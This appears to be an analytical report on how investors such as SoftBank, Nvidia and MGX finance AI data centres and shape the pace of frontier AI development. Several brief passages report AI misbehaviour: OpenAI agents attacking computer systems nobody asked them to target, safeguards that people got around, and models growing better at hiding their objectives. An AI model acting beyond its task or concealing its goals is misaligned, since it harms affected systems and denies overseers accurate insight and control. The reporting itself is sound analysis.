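A lab that cuts its prices has to sell more computing to earn the same revenue, and it has to reserve that computing years before it knows who will buy it. OpenAI signs cloud contracts and also leases whole data centres. One of its landlords is SB Energy, an American developer that SoftBank controls. An investor like SoftBank can therefore affect construction in two ways, by giving the lab money for rent and by building the data centre.

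### From an investor's money to a finished building

OpenAI's biggest lease is for a campus called PORTS-Pike in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would rent about 8 gigawatts there for 20 years, and that SB Energy would build, own and operate the site. OpenAI plans to pay out of revenue, cash flow and "capital raised from investors". SoftBank invests in OpenAI and controls SB Energy, so some of the money it invests could go to SB Energy as rent.

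SB Energy needs the lease to raise money for construction. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $138.7 million, but that it had a backlog of $430 billion in future payments from data-centre customers. Lenders can treat those payments as the source of their repayment. OpenAI owes nothing until a building is ready, but after that it must pay rent even if its own customers leave and half the computers stand idle.

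Lenders also have to judge whether OpenAI will still be paying in the 2040s. To reassure them, Nvidia, which will supply all the computing equipment at the site, has guaranteed the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes the terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia makes up the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale. If the minimum were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered only $6 billion, for example, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that amount, but the debt would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt. Nvidia can also take over the lease, and the computers could then keep running for someone else.

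Under its guarantee, Nvidia will pay no more than $105 billion in total. The guarantee lapses if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that lenders did not yet trust OpenAI's promise alone. It takes effect only when a building is ready for use, and it ends if OpenAI leaves on terms the lease allows. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that SB Energy's leases give the tenant termination rights tied to milestones. If SB Energy finished a building too late and OpenAI ended the lease, Nvidia would owe nothing. SB Energy, its lenders and SoftBank therefore bear most of the risk during construction, and afterwards OpenAI bears it first and Nvidia second.

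### The yearly bill for one gigawatt

Developers usually measure a data centre by the power that reaches its computers. SB Energy (2026) says it and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of generation in Ohio to supply 8 gigawatts of computing. *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (The News International, 2026) cites The Information's figure of $500 billion or more for the campus, including chips. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a New York Times figure of up to $500 billion. At $500 billion, each gigawatt of computing would cost $62.5 billion.

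The rent covers only part of this. SB Energy's customers have contracted for 8.8 gigawatts, according to a summary of its filing by Quartr, a financial data service. If the $430 billion backlog covers all of that capacity over 20 years, the rent is about $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt. At 7% interest, that would repay roughly $25 billion of construction costs per gigawatt. Nvidia's guarantee also works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt, so the estimate is probably close.

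The remaining $37.5 billion would go on servers and chips, which the tenant supplies. If OpenAI paid for them over five years, also at 7% interest, it would owe $9.1 billion a year. The table also assumes that a fully used data centre supports enough sales for computing costs to equal 58% of revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

| Billions of dollars a year, for one gigawatt | Full use | Half use |
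|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Payments for servers and chips | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Revenue needed to cover both | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Revenue needed per gigawatt actually in use | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| Revenue if the lab keeps its prices the same | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| Left for salaries, electricity and everything else | 8.3 | −1.6 |

If only half the capacity were used, a lab would have to charge twice as much for each hour of computing to cover the same payments. If it kept its prices, it could not pay for the building and chips, let alone its staff. The actual payments are probably somewhat higher. SB Energy has to take its running costs and profit out of the rent, so the building must cost less than $25 billion and the equipment more, and a lab has to pay for equipment much sooner than for a building.

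The lease commits OpenAI to only about a fifth of this bill. If demand fell before OpenAI had bought the chips, it could leave a building empty and lose $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt instead of $11.5 billion. For the whole campus, the rent would be about $20 billion a year and the full bill about $92 billion. OpenAI's total revenue was running at $40 billion a year in July 2026, though it has until 2032 to grow large enough to use the last of the buildings.

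### Stargate since January 2025

SoftBank's part in OpenAI's data centres began with Stargate, a project the two companies announced at the White House in January 2025. They planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX were the first to put in equity. According to TechInformed, SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility".

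Oracle soon accounted for about two thirds of the planned capacity. In July 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to develop 4.5 gigawatts in the United States. That September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank chose five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Oracle also supplies the computing at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built. OpenAI could evidently get several gigawatts from a supplier that did not hold a large stake in OpenAI.

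SoftBank's own contribution in Texas is smaller. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, which would build a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County. Customers have so far contracted for 753 megawatts of computing there. SB Energy is also building a 50-megawatt first phase at Cosmos, a former 3M site in Travis County. Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) quotes the prospectus as naming SoftBank, not OpenAI, as the customer at Cosmos. SoftBank is therefore both an investor in SB Energy and its customer at Cosmos, so no outside tenant would share the loss if SoftBank did not need the space.

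To win OpenAI as its main tenant in Milam County, SB Energy gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. They were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy accounts for them as a discount on the rent. If Milam County's rent per gigawatt matches the estimate above, the January value was about a tenth of what OpenAI would pay there over 20 years. Such a large inducement suggests that OpenAI could have rented elsewhere.

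### The Ohio campus

By November 2026, SB Energy had 0.8 gigawatts of data centres under construction, all in Texas. The other 8 gigawatts of its contracted capacity are in Ohio, where satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The site is a former uranium enrichment plant, and its existing power lines are a large part of its appeal. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to come online in 2028, largely using infrastructure that the local utility, AEP, already has. The other nine tenths of the campus need new power plants and transmission lines. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts the cost of the power plant at $33 billion and the lines at $4.2 billion.

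A different group of investors is supposed to pay for the gas plants. Under a partnership between the American and Japanese governments, a company jointly owned by the US Commerce Department and an affiliate of a Japanese state lender would own about 9.2 gigawatts of generation, and a SoftBank affiliate would operate it. But SB Energy warns in its prospectus that it has no signed agreement, even a non-binding one, with anyone to fund, build or own the plants. In mid-November, the first plant, of 1.77 gigawatts, was before Ohio's siting board, a second, of 5 gigawatts, was at an earlier stage, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline.

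The regional grid operator, PJM, still had to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project in October, when the project included about 10 gigawatts of demand and 10.2 gigawatts of new gas generation (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). The analysts consulted for *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more potential problems than benefits in the power plant.

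Nvidia's support covers only about half the campus. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that the final guarantee was much smaller than the $250 billion commitment first planned. Nvidia may choose to back the remaining 3.78 gigawatts later. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE. SB Energy can end a lease if the required credit support does not arrive in time, so the second half of the campus depends on a wealthy company agreeing to guarantee OpenAI's rent.

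Pike County has tried to protect itself in case the project ends up smaller than planned. Under terms Pike County (2026) proposed in November, SB Energy would pay about $1.5 billion in place of property taxes if it built all 17 planned buildings. It would owe $120 million of this by September 2029 even if no building was operating. The rest would depend on how many buildings it built, so the county would still miss out on most of the money if the campus stalled.

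SB Energy also hoped to raise money by listing its shares, and filed to do so in September, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the listing could slip into 2027. Nvidia has already paid $1.5 billion for shares and promised to buy another $1.5 billion worth, but that promise expires in May 2027 if the listing hasn't happened. Each sum is small compared with the cost of the campus, but a failed listing would make lenders more cautious about financing the rest.

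### Was the $3.7 billion charge a cancelled data centre?

SoftBank lost $3.7 billion on power equipment for American data centres, but the loss does not show that it cancelled a data centre. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) breaks down the figure from SoftBank's November report. About $2.85 billion was advance payments that suppliers would not refund, and the other $0.88 billion came from changing and settling contracts. By the end of September, SoftBank had paid out $9.48 billion under these arrangements.

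The equipment was mainly for gas-fired power. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbine capacity and later cancelled reservations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. Elon Musk had claimed a few days earlier that SoftBank was defaulting on turbine orders, which SoftBank denied. SoftBank Group and its Vision Fund 2 had both invested in the buyer, a subsidiary called SilverBands 7, according to 界面新闻's *软银调整美国AI数据中心发电设备采购计划，确认5972亿日元损失* (2026).

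SoftBank first linked the charge to existing and planned data centres in Ohio and then called it "completely unrelated", according to a Financial Times report cited by Wilkins (2026) in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*. The second account is hard to accept, because SoftBank's financial report names PORTS-Pike among the projects for which it had arranged the equipment. But SB Energy still says it has access to enough turbines for its schedule, and 13 gigawatts was well above the 9.2 gigawatts planned for Ohio. SoftBank probably ordered more than it turned out to need across several projects.

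SoftBank may recover part of the loss, because its subsidiary could receive up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years if it buys more equipment. SoftBank could not estimate the value of these rebates and left them out of its accounts. So far, the company that reserved the turbines has borne the whole cost of the change in plans, while OpenAI owed nothing because it pays only for finished capacity.

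### Abu Dhabi's campus and the Aligned purchase

Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt project inside Abu Dhabi's planned 5-gigawatt campus, is further along than the Ohio project. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that Khazna, a data-centre company owned by G42, has finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the buildings as entering commissioning, the testing done before they go into service.

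G42 is developing the site with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Hancock puts the cost of the entire campus at about $30 billion, but that would be only $6 billion a gigawatt, a tenth of the Ohio figure. The $30 billion is more plausibly the cost of the first gigawatt, and even then it may leave out some of the chips. The partners have not published how they would share a loss. As developer, G42 would probably bear much of any loss caused by tenants using less capacity than they planned. It has the support of a government that wants the campus for its own reasons.

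War has since put the single-campus design in doubt. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. Reuters reported that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground (relayed in Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Work on the original site has continued, and three months later Khazna had finished its two buildings there and was preparing for the next phase.

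Electricity may be another limit. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A government can order new power stations more easily than a lab can, which is one reason a state partner might speed up construction.

MGX's joint purchase of Aligned Data Centers added less computing capacity than one might expect from its $40 billion price. Aligned already had more than 5 gigawatts of data centres built or planned in the Americas when the buyers announced the deal in October 2025. Most of the money went to the previous owners, who had already paid for the existing buildings. The purchase creates new capacity only if MGX and its partners complete more of the planned sites than the old owners would have. As owners, they also bear the loss if tenants leave.

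### HUMAIN's data centre for xAI

In November 2025 HUMAIN and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI about three months later. This order makes it unlikely that the investment secured the data centre deal, although the companies may have discussed both deals together.

The announced capacity is far more than HUMAIN's first chip licence would allow. An Nvidia GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 35,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts. That is a seventh of the planned site's capacity, though xAI or another American company could bring in more chips under its own licence. HUMAIN and xAI have not published a lease, so it is unclear who would pay for unused capacity.

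The main projects compare as follows:

| Project | Capacity announced | Running in early December 2026 | Who pays | Who bears the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW of power; 753 MW of computing contracted | None as of SB Energy's filing | SB Energy builds; OpenAI rents | OpenAI while it can pay, then SB Energy and its lenders |
| Cosmos, Texas | 50 MW in the first phase | None as of SB Energy's filing | SB Energy builds; SoftBank rents | SoftBank, as tenant and as main owner |
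| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8 GW | None; land cleared | SB Energy builds; OpenAI rents; public funds are to pay for gas plants | OpenAI, then Nvidia for the first 4.25 GW up to $105 billion |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | None; 200 MW in commissioning | G42 and partners | Not published; probably G42 for much of it |
| Aligned Data Centers | More than 5 GW, including existing sites | Part of it | MGX and its co-owners; tenants rent | Tenants during their leases, then the owners |
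| HUMAIN and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | None known | Not published | Not published |

### Did investors change what was built, or only pay for it?

OpenAI says it chose how much capacity to rent in Ohio by projecting what it would need for training and for customers. Its early reliance on Oracle supports this. OpenAI would probably still have wanted many gigawatts if SoftBank had never invested.

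SoftBank had more influence over the location. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* covered plans for Pike County in March 2026. The Information later reported that OpenAI was in talks over a "proposed" campus of 10 gigawatts, and OpenAI signed its lease in August. SB Energy had therefore chosen the site and its approximate size before OpenAI signed, though it may well have had OpenAI in mind. It planned to build power plants, transmission lines and data centres together instead of waiting for a crowded grid to supply several gigawatts. Few developers could attempt that without a parent company able to spend billions of dollars on turbines in advance.

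Nvidia's effect on the size of the campus is better documented. Its guarantee made the first 4.25 gigawatts easier to finance, and under the contracts the rest depends on a second guarantor. This influence comes mainly from Nvidia's strong credit and its wish to sell chips, since its 3.5% stake in OpenAI gives it no say over leases.

In Abu Dhabi, the government clearly influenced where OpenAI's partners built. The evidence that MGX's shareholding did so is weaker, since Anthropic accepted money from MGX without agreeing to build in the Gulf. Still, investments and agreements on local projects often come close together. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026 covering energy, investment and public services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining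 its next round, which might raise $20 billion to $30 billion. A lab hoping for such an investment has a reason to agree to local projects, but the timing alone does not show that the funds asked for anything.

Investors' money has not always been enough to get a site built. OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the United Kingdom in early 2026 because of regulation and high energy costs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in the same few months, so it could have afforded the project, but it evidently preferred to spend the money where power was cheaper and permits were easier to get.

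### The case that investor-landlords build too much

An ordinary landlord earns little beyond rent from a tenant's success, so it has reason to turn down a tenant that might fail. SoftBank, as well as being OpenAI's landlord, owns about 13% of the company. If a huge lease persuades other investors that OpenAI will keep growing, and they value it 10% higher, SoftBank's stake gains about $11 billion. That is more than six months' rent on the whole Ohio campus, and SoftBank would record it years before most of the buildings opened. SoftBank can therefore gain from announcing a larger campus than a more cautious landlord would build.

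Nvidia's incentives are similar. On the estimate above, 4.25 gigawatts would need about $160 billion of servers and chips, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment. In return, it has promised to pay up to $105 billion, but only if OpenAI fails and nobody else wants the buildings at a good price. The promise looks cheap while demand is strong, but if OpenAI failed because customers wanted less AI, new tenants would be scarce and Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling too.

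If OpenAI struggled, SoftBank could lose it as a tenant while its stake in the company fell in value, the combination Singh warned of. The turbine charge is a small example of what happens when a plan changes. SoftBank paid for equipment because it expected to need the power, then paid more to get out of the contracts.

So far, these incentives have produced more commitments than construction. SB Energy had started building less than a tenth of its 8.8 contracted gigawatts. It can add buildings one at a time, and OpenAI owes rent only on those SB Energy completes. If demand weakened in 2027, SB Energy could leave much of the Ohio site as cleared land. It would lose what it had spent on site preparation and power, but nobody would have to pay for a large, empty data centre.

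### The case that computing is scarce

Anthropic's costly short-notice rentals are one sign that the labs have too little computing capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote in late November that rental prices were rising for large, connected blocks of chips and falling for small ones. His company SpaceX rents out computing capacity, so he has an interest in making demand sound strong. If he is right, the shortage is in the large sites that labs want, and owners of smaller ones may already have built too much.

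Equipment shortages and local opposition seem to limit the strongest borrowers more than money does. Reuters reported in June that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a $35 billion expansion of Anthropic's capacity. SB Energy's prospectus lists long waits for power equipment and growing opposition to data centres among its risks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of registered American voters who opposed having a data centre nearby rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in June and July, according to EconoTimes. Memory chips have also been scarce. This may be one reason Anthropic took on Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as shareholders, though none of them has said that its investment gives Anthropic priority.

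The Ohio campus shows why these limits are hard to separate from money. Nine tenths of the campus is waiting for electricity, but the gas plants that would provide it have no financing. Even if an investor paid for the plants, they would still need the siting board's approval, a completed PJM study and a pipeline that has not been built. More money can buy a place in the queue for turbines, as SoftBank's $9.48 billion did, but it shortens the queue only if manufacturers expand production.

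A general surplus of large data centres looks unlikely before 2028, because too few of the planned ones can open by then. The risk of a surplus grows after that, as SB Energy finishes buildings that OpenAI agreed to rent based on forecasts made in 2026. Once the first 800 megawatts in Ohio are ready, OpenAI will owe about $2 billion a year in rent, plus roughly $7 billion for the chips inside.

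## Do investors speed development up or slow it down?

A lab that has to pay for its data centres whether or not customers come has a reason to release better models quickly. Investors may add to that pressure, because they fund training and want their shares to rise. But an investor with holdings across the whole economy could lose more from an AI disaster than from a slow year at one lab. Both arguments rest mostly on incentives, though events in the autumn of 2026 provided a partial test.

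### What investors' money buys

Training better models takes more computing, and investors have paid for much of it. Without their money, Anthropic could have afforded at most half of what it spent on computing in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. On that trend, a lab with half the computing would be five or six months behind. The estimate of the lag is rough, since some of Anthropic's computing served customers and better algorithms also improve models. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered its computing bill, so investors' money now matters more for speed at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

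A lab that raises money every few months needs something to show investors each time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash and calls this "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he gives no example of an investor asking for a faster release.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI reportedly depended partly on a technological milestone, and Google's investment in Anthropic depends partly on revenue. A technological milestone directly rewards faster development, while a revenue target rewards it only if better models bring in customers. Amazon has paid without saying which milestone OpenAI met, so it is unclear whether the condition made anyone work faster.

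### Deadlines and borrowed money

SoftBank would like OpenAI to be worth as much as possible before its loans come due, including a two-year bank loan due in September 2028, and an impressive new model might help. But OpenAI owes these banks nothing, and SoftBank repaid the bridge loan six months early without OpenAI going public. OpenAI's own deadlines are its payments to landlords and cloud companies.

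Borrowing can also make an owner too willing to gamble. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 next year and must choose between a safe plan and a gamble with even odds:

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 100 | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Lenders receive | 80 | 80 | 30 | 55 |
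| Owners receive | 20 | 70 | 0 | 35 |

The gamble is worth 10 less on average, but the owners prefer it because their expected payoff is 35 instead of 20. They keep everything above 80 if it succeeds, and the lenders take most of the loss if it fails. Without the debt, the owners would choose the safe plan. Economists call this risk-shifting. Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or restrict what the borrower may do.

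SoftBank is far from this position. On the October estimate, its holdings are worth about five times its net debt, so they would have to fall by about four fifths before its lenders as a group lost money. Until then, SoftBank bears most of its own losses. Its August loan may even discourage gambling, because the banks can ask for cash if OpenAI's price falls far enough. If AI shares collapsed, SoftBank might want OpenAI to try a long shot, but it cannot appoint directors who would vote for one.

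The labs have little ordinary debt, but their take-or-pay contracts resemble it, because suppliers would go unpaid if a lab failed. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's computing contracts total about $735 billion, judging by Microsoft's share of them. That equals about 18 years of revenue at its July pace. A lab that could no longer make these payments might rush out a poorly tested model because its shareholders had little left to lose. Neither lab seems close to that, since investors recently valued each at more than $1 trillion.

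| Pressure to go faster | On the lab | On the investor |
|---|---|---|
| More money buys more computing | Yes, especially at OpenAI | No |
| Funding rounds reward visible progress | Yes, while it needs private money | Yes, because a higher price raises its reported gains |
| Loans with due dates | No, though it has payments to suppliers | Yes, on SoftBank |
| Risk-shifting | Only if it struggled to pay its suppliers | Weak, unless SoftBank's holdings collapsed |

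### Owners who would lose from a disaster

Suppose a fund has 1% of its wealth in a lab. Faster development would raise the lab's value by 10%, but would also add a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster that halved the value of everything the fund owns. The fund would gain 0.1% of its wealth but lose 0.25% on average from the added risk, so it should want the lab to slow down. An investor with a quarter of its wealth in the lab would gain 2.5% and lose the same 0.25%, so it should want the lab to speed up.

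By this reasoning, GIC should be cautious because its investments are widely spread. SoftBank should favour speed because about a quarter of its holdings are in OpenAI and about half are in Arm. MGX is a sovereign fund, but it invests only in AI and related infrastructure, so its interests are closer to SoftBank's. These are inferences from what the investors own, and none of the three appears to have published such a calculation.

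A fund that owns a little of everything would also gain if AI made the rest of the economy more productive, so it might favour speed if it thought a disaster very unlikely. It has little power to slow the field on its own. If it refused to buy a lab's shares, other investors would probably buy them, and the fund would give up its profit without slowing development.

Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who believed this should be willing to give up a holding worth 1% of its wealth to lower the probability by one percentage point. GIC and other diversified investors bought more of Anthropic instead. They may not share Amodei's estimate, or may think refusing to invest would have made no difference.

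Long-term funds also have reason to worry about lawsuits, but shareholders can normally lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm a company does. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Damages could therefore wipe out its shareholders, which gives them a strong reason to want the company to be careful. But a disaster ten times worse than that would cost them nothing more on those shares. The reputational risk is harder to estimate, because a fund with a stake of 1% or 2% could plausibly say it had no control.

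### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to be first to build a powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because safety takes effort away from the race, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level alone sets the risk. If the winner chose 0.3, the probability of disaster is 70%.

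A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for its rival. If enmity is 1, the rival will give up all safety to win, for a score of 0.5. The leader can then afford a safety level of only 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The rival then expects 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, from losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it worse off, so it lets the leader win. For two teams that know each other's capabilities:

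leader's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not apply the model to investors, but a shared owner could lower enmity by giving each lab a reason to value the other's success. The weight that a lab's managers put on a rival's profit, as in the common-ownership formula, would correspond to 1 minus enmity. Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would produce a weight of about 7% if they carried ordinary votes. In the example above, that changes the risk as follows:

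| Ownership | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared owners | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Stakes like Amazon's, with votes | 0.93 | 0.32 | 68% |
| A much larger overlap | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Nearly the same owners | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Amazon's overlapping stakes would therefore make very little difference to safety, and even this estimate is too high because it assumes votes that Amazon lacks. Shared ownership would make development much safer only if the same investors largely controlled both labs.

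The model also suggests ways investors could make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that it rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Investors have helped fund several competing labs, and they expect a lab to show them what it can do, which lets its rivals see how far behind they are. This too is inference, and the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real labs release AI models every few weeks and can change course after an accident.

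### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, who led a lab that was about to list its shares, asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for safety research.

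Amodei did not propose to stop training. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first alone:

- outside evaluators would work inside each lab, with access like an employee's;
- labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The race model supports coordination for the same reason, since a lab that puts more effort into safety on its own may lose to a less careful one. Karpf objects that when Amodei proposed this, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

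Three competitors replied favourably the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Google is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, but Hassabis spoke as the head of a rival lab, so his reply is weak evidence of what Google wants as a shareholder.

### The share fall of 14 September

AI shares fell around the world the following Monday, and Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to the weekend's warnings. SoftBank fell by as much as 13%, its steepest drop since 17 July, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026). The memory-chip maker Kioxia fell 9.8%, SK hynix 5.3%, Samsung and Tokyo Electron 3.7% each, and TSMC 1.2%, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026).

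The call for slower development does not explain all of SoftBank's fall. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, which delayed SoftBank's chance to sell or borrow against listed stock. News of SoftBank's latest bank loan came out the same day. The other five companies fell by an average of 4.7% and, as far as the reports show, had no such news of their own. If the slowdown call affected SoftBank as much as it affected them, other causes account for about 8 of its 13 percentage points. But SoftBank is more indebted and depends more on OpenAI, so the call alone would probably have made it fall further than the chip makers.

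The fall also came after SoftBank's shares had gained about 22% in the previous week, according to *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026). Even at Monday's low, they were about 6% higher than before that rise, so some of the sellers may simply have been taking profits.

The reaction suggests that shareholders expected a slowdown to reduce spending on chips and data centres. It is weaker evidence of whether they thought slowing down was a good idea. A pension fund could believe that slower development would make the world safer and still sell its chip shares because it expected chipmakers' profits to fall.

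Lenders and private investors were much less alarmed. The banks had committed to SoftBank's loan before the essay appeared, so their decision doesn't show how they viewed the slowdown. But SoftBank was meeting bond investors in New York that week and had raised $10 billion from dollar bonds by the end of September. OpenAI's reported autumn round and Anthropic's listing each valued the lab far above its spring round.

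These investors may have doubted that the labs would slow down, or thought that a shared slowdown would do the labs little harm. Training is one of a lab's largest costs, so if every lab trained less, each could save money without falling behind, but chip makers would lose sales. This could explain why investors kept buying shares in the labs after the warnings had hurt chip makers, although the labs' rapid growth could also explain it.

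### The subscribers' lawsuit

Competition lawyers also worry that labs might benefit by slowing together. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They want to represent all American subscribers to those services. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

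The plaintiffs rely largely on what the companies' leaders said publicly on 12 September. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, but a court may not consider replies to an essay an agreement. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they received less. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models four days after the suit.

If the labs did make a binding agreement, good intentions might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because competition would endanger the public, and held that such arguments belonged before Congress. The subscribers similarly do not object to labs asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that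 private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Shared investors could not easily get around the law either. If Nvidia or MGX, which own shares in all three labs, carried promises to slow down from one lab to another, a court could still find that the labs had made an agreement.

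### What Anthropic told people buying its shares

Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks after Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down alone. Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators but thinks the rest of the plan works only if the whole industry takes part. An investor could therefore support Amodei's proposal without expecting Anthropic to lose sales to a faster rival.

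Mowshowitz also describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei, its chief executive, had written in September that the industry must pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wants AI to do much of its research while people still control the pace, but the company was asking investors to fund a process that Amodei wanted to limit.

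A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus to warn that this process was well under way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Rijo reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Meeting the definition would trigger further safety rules, so investors knew before they bought that these might soon apply.

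Anthropic also listed reasons those precautions might fail. It conceded that its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan reports that the company also warned that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure.

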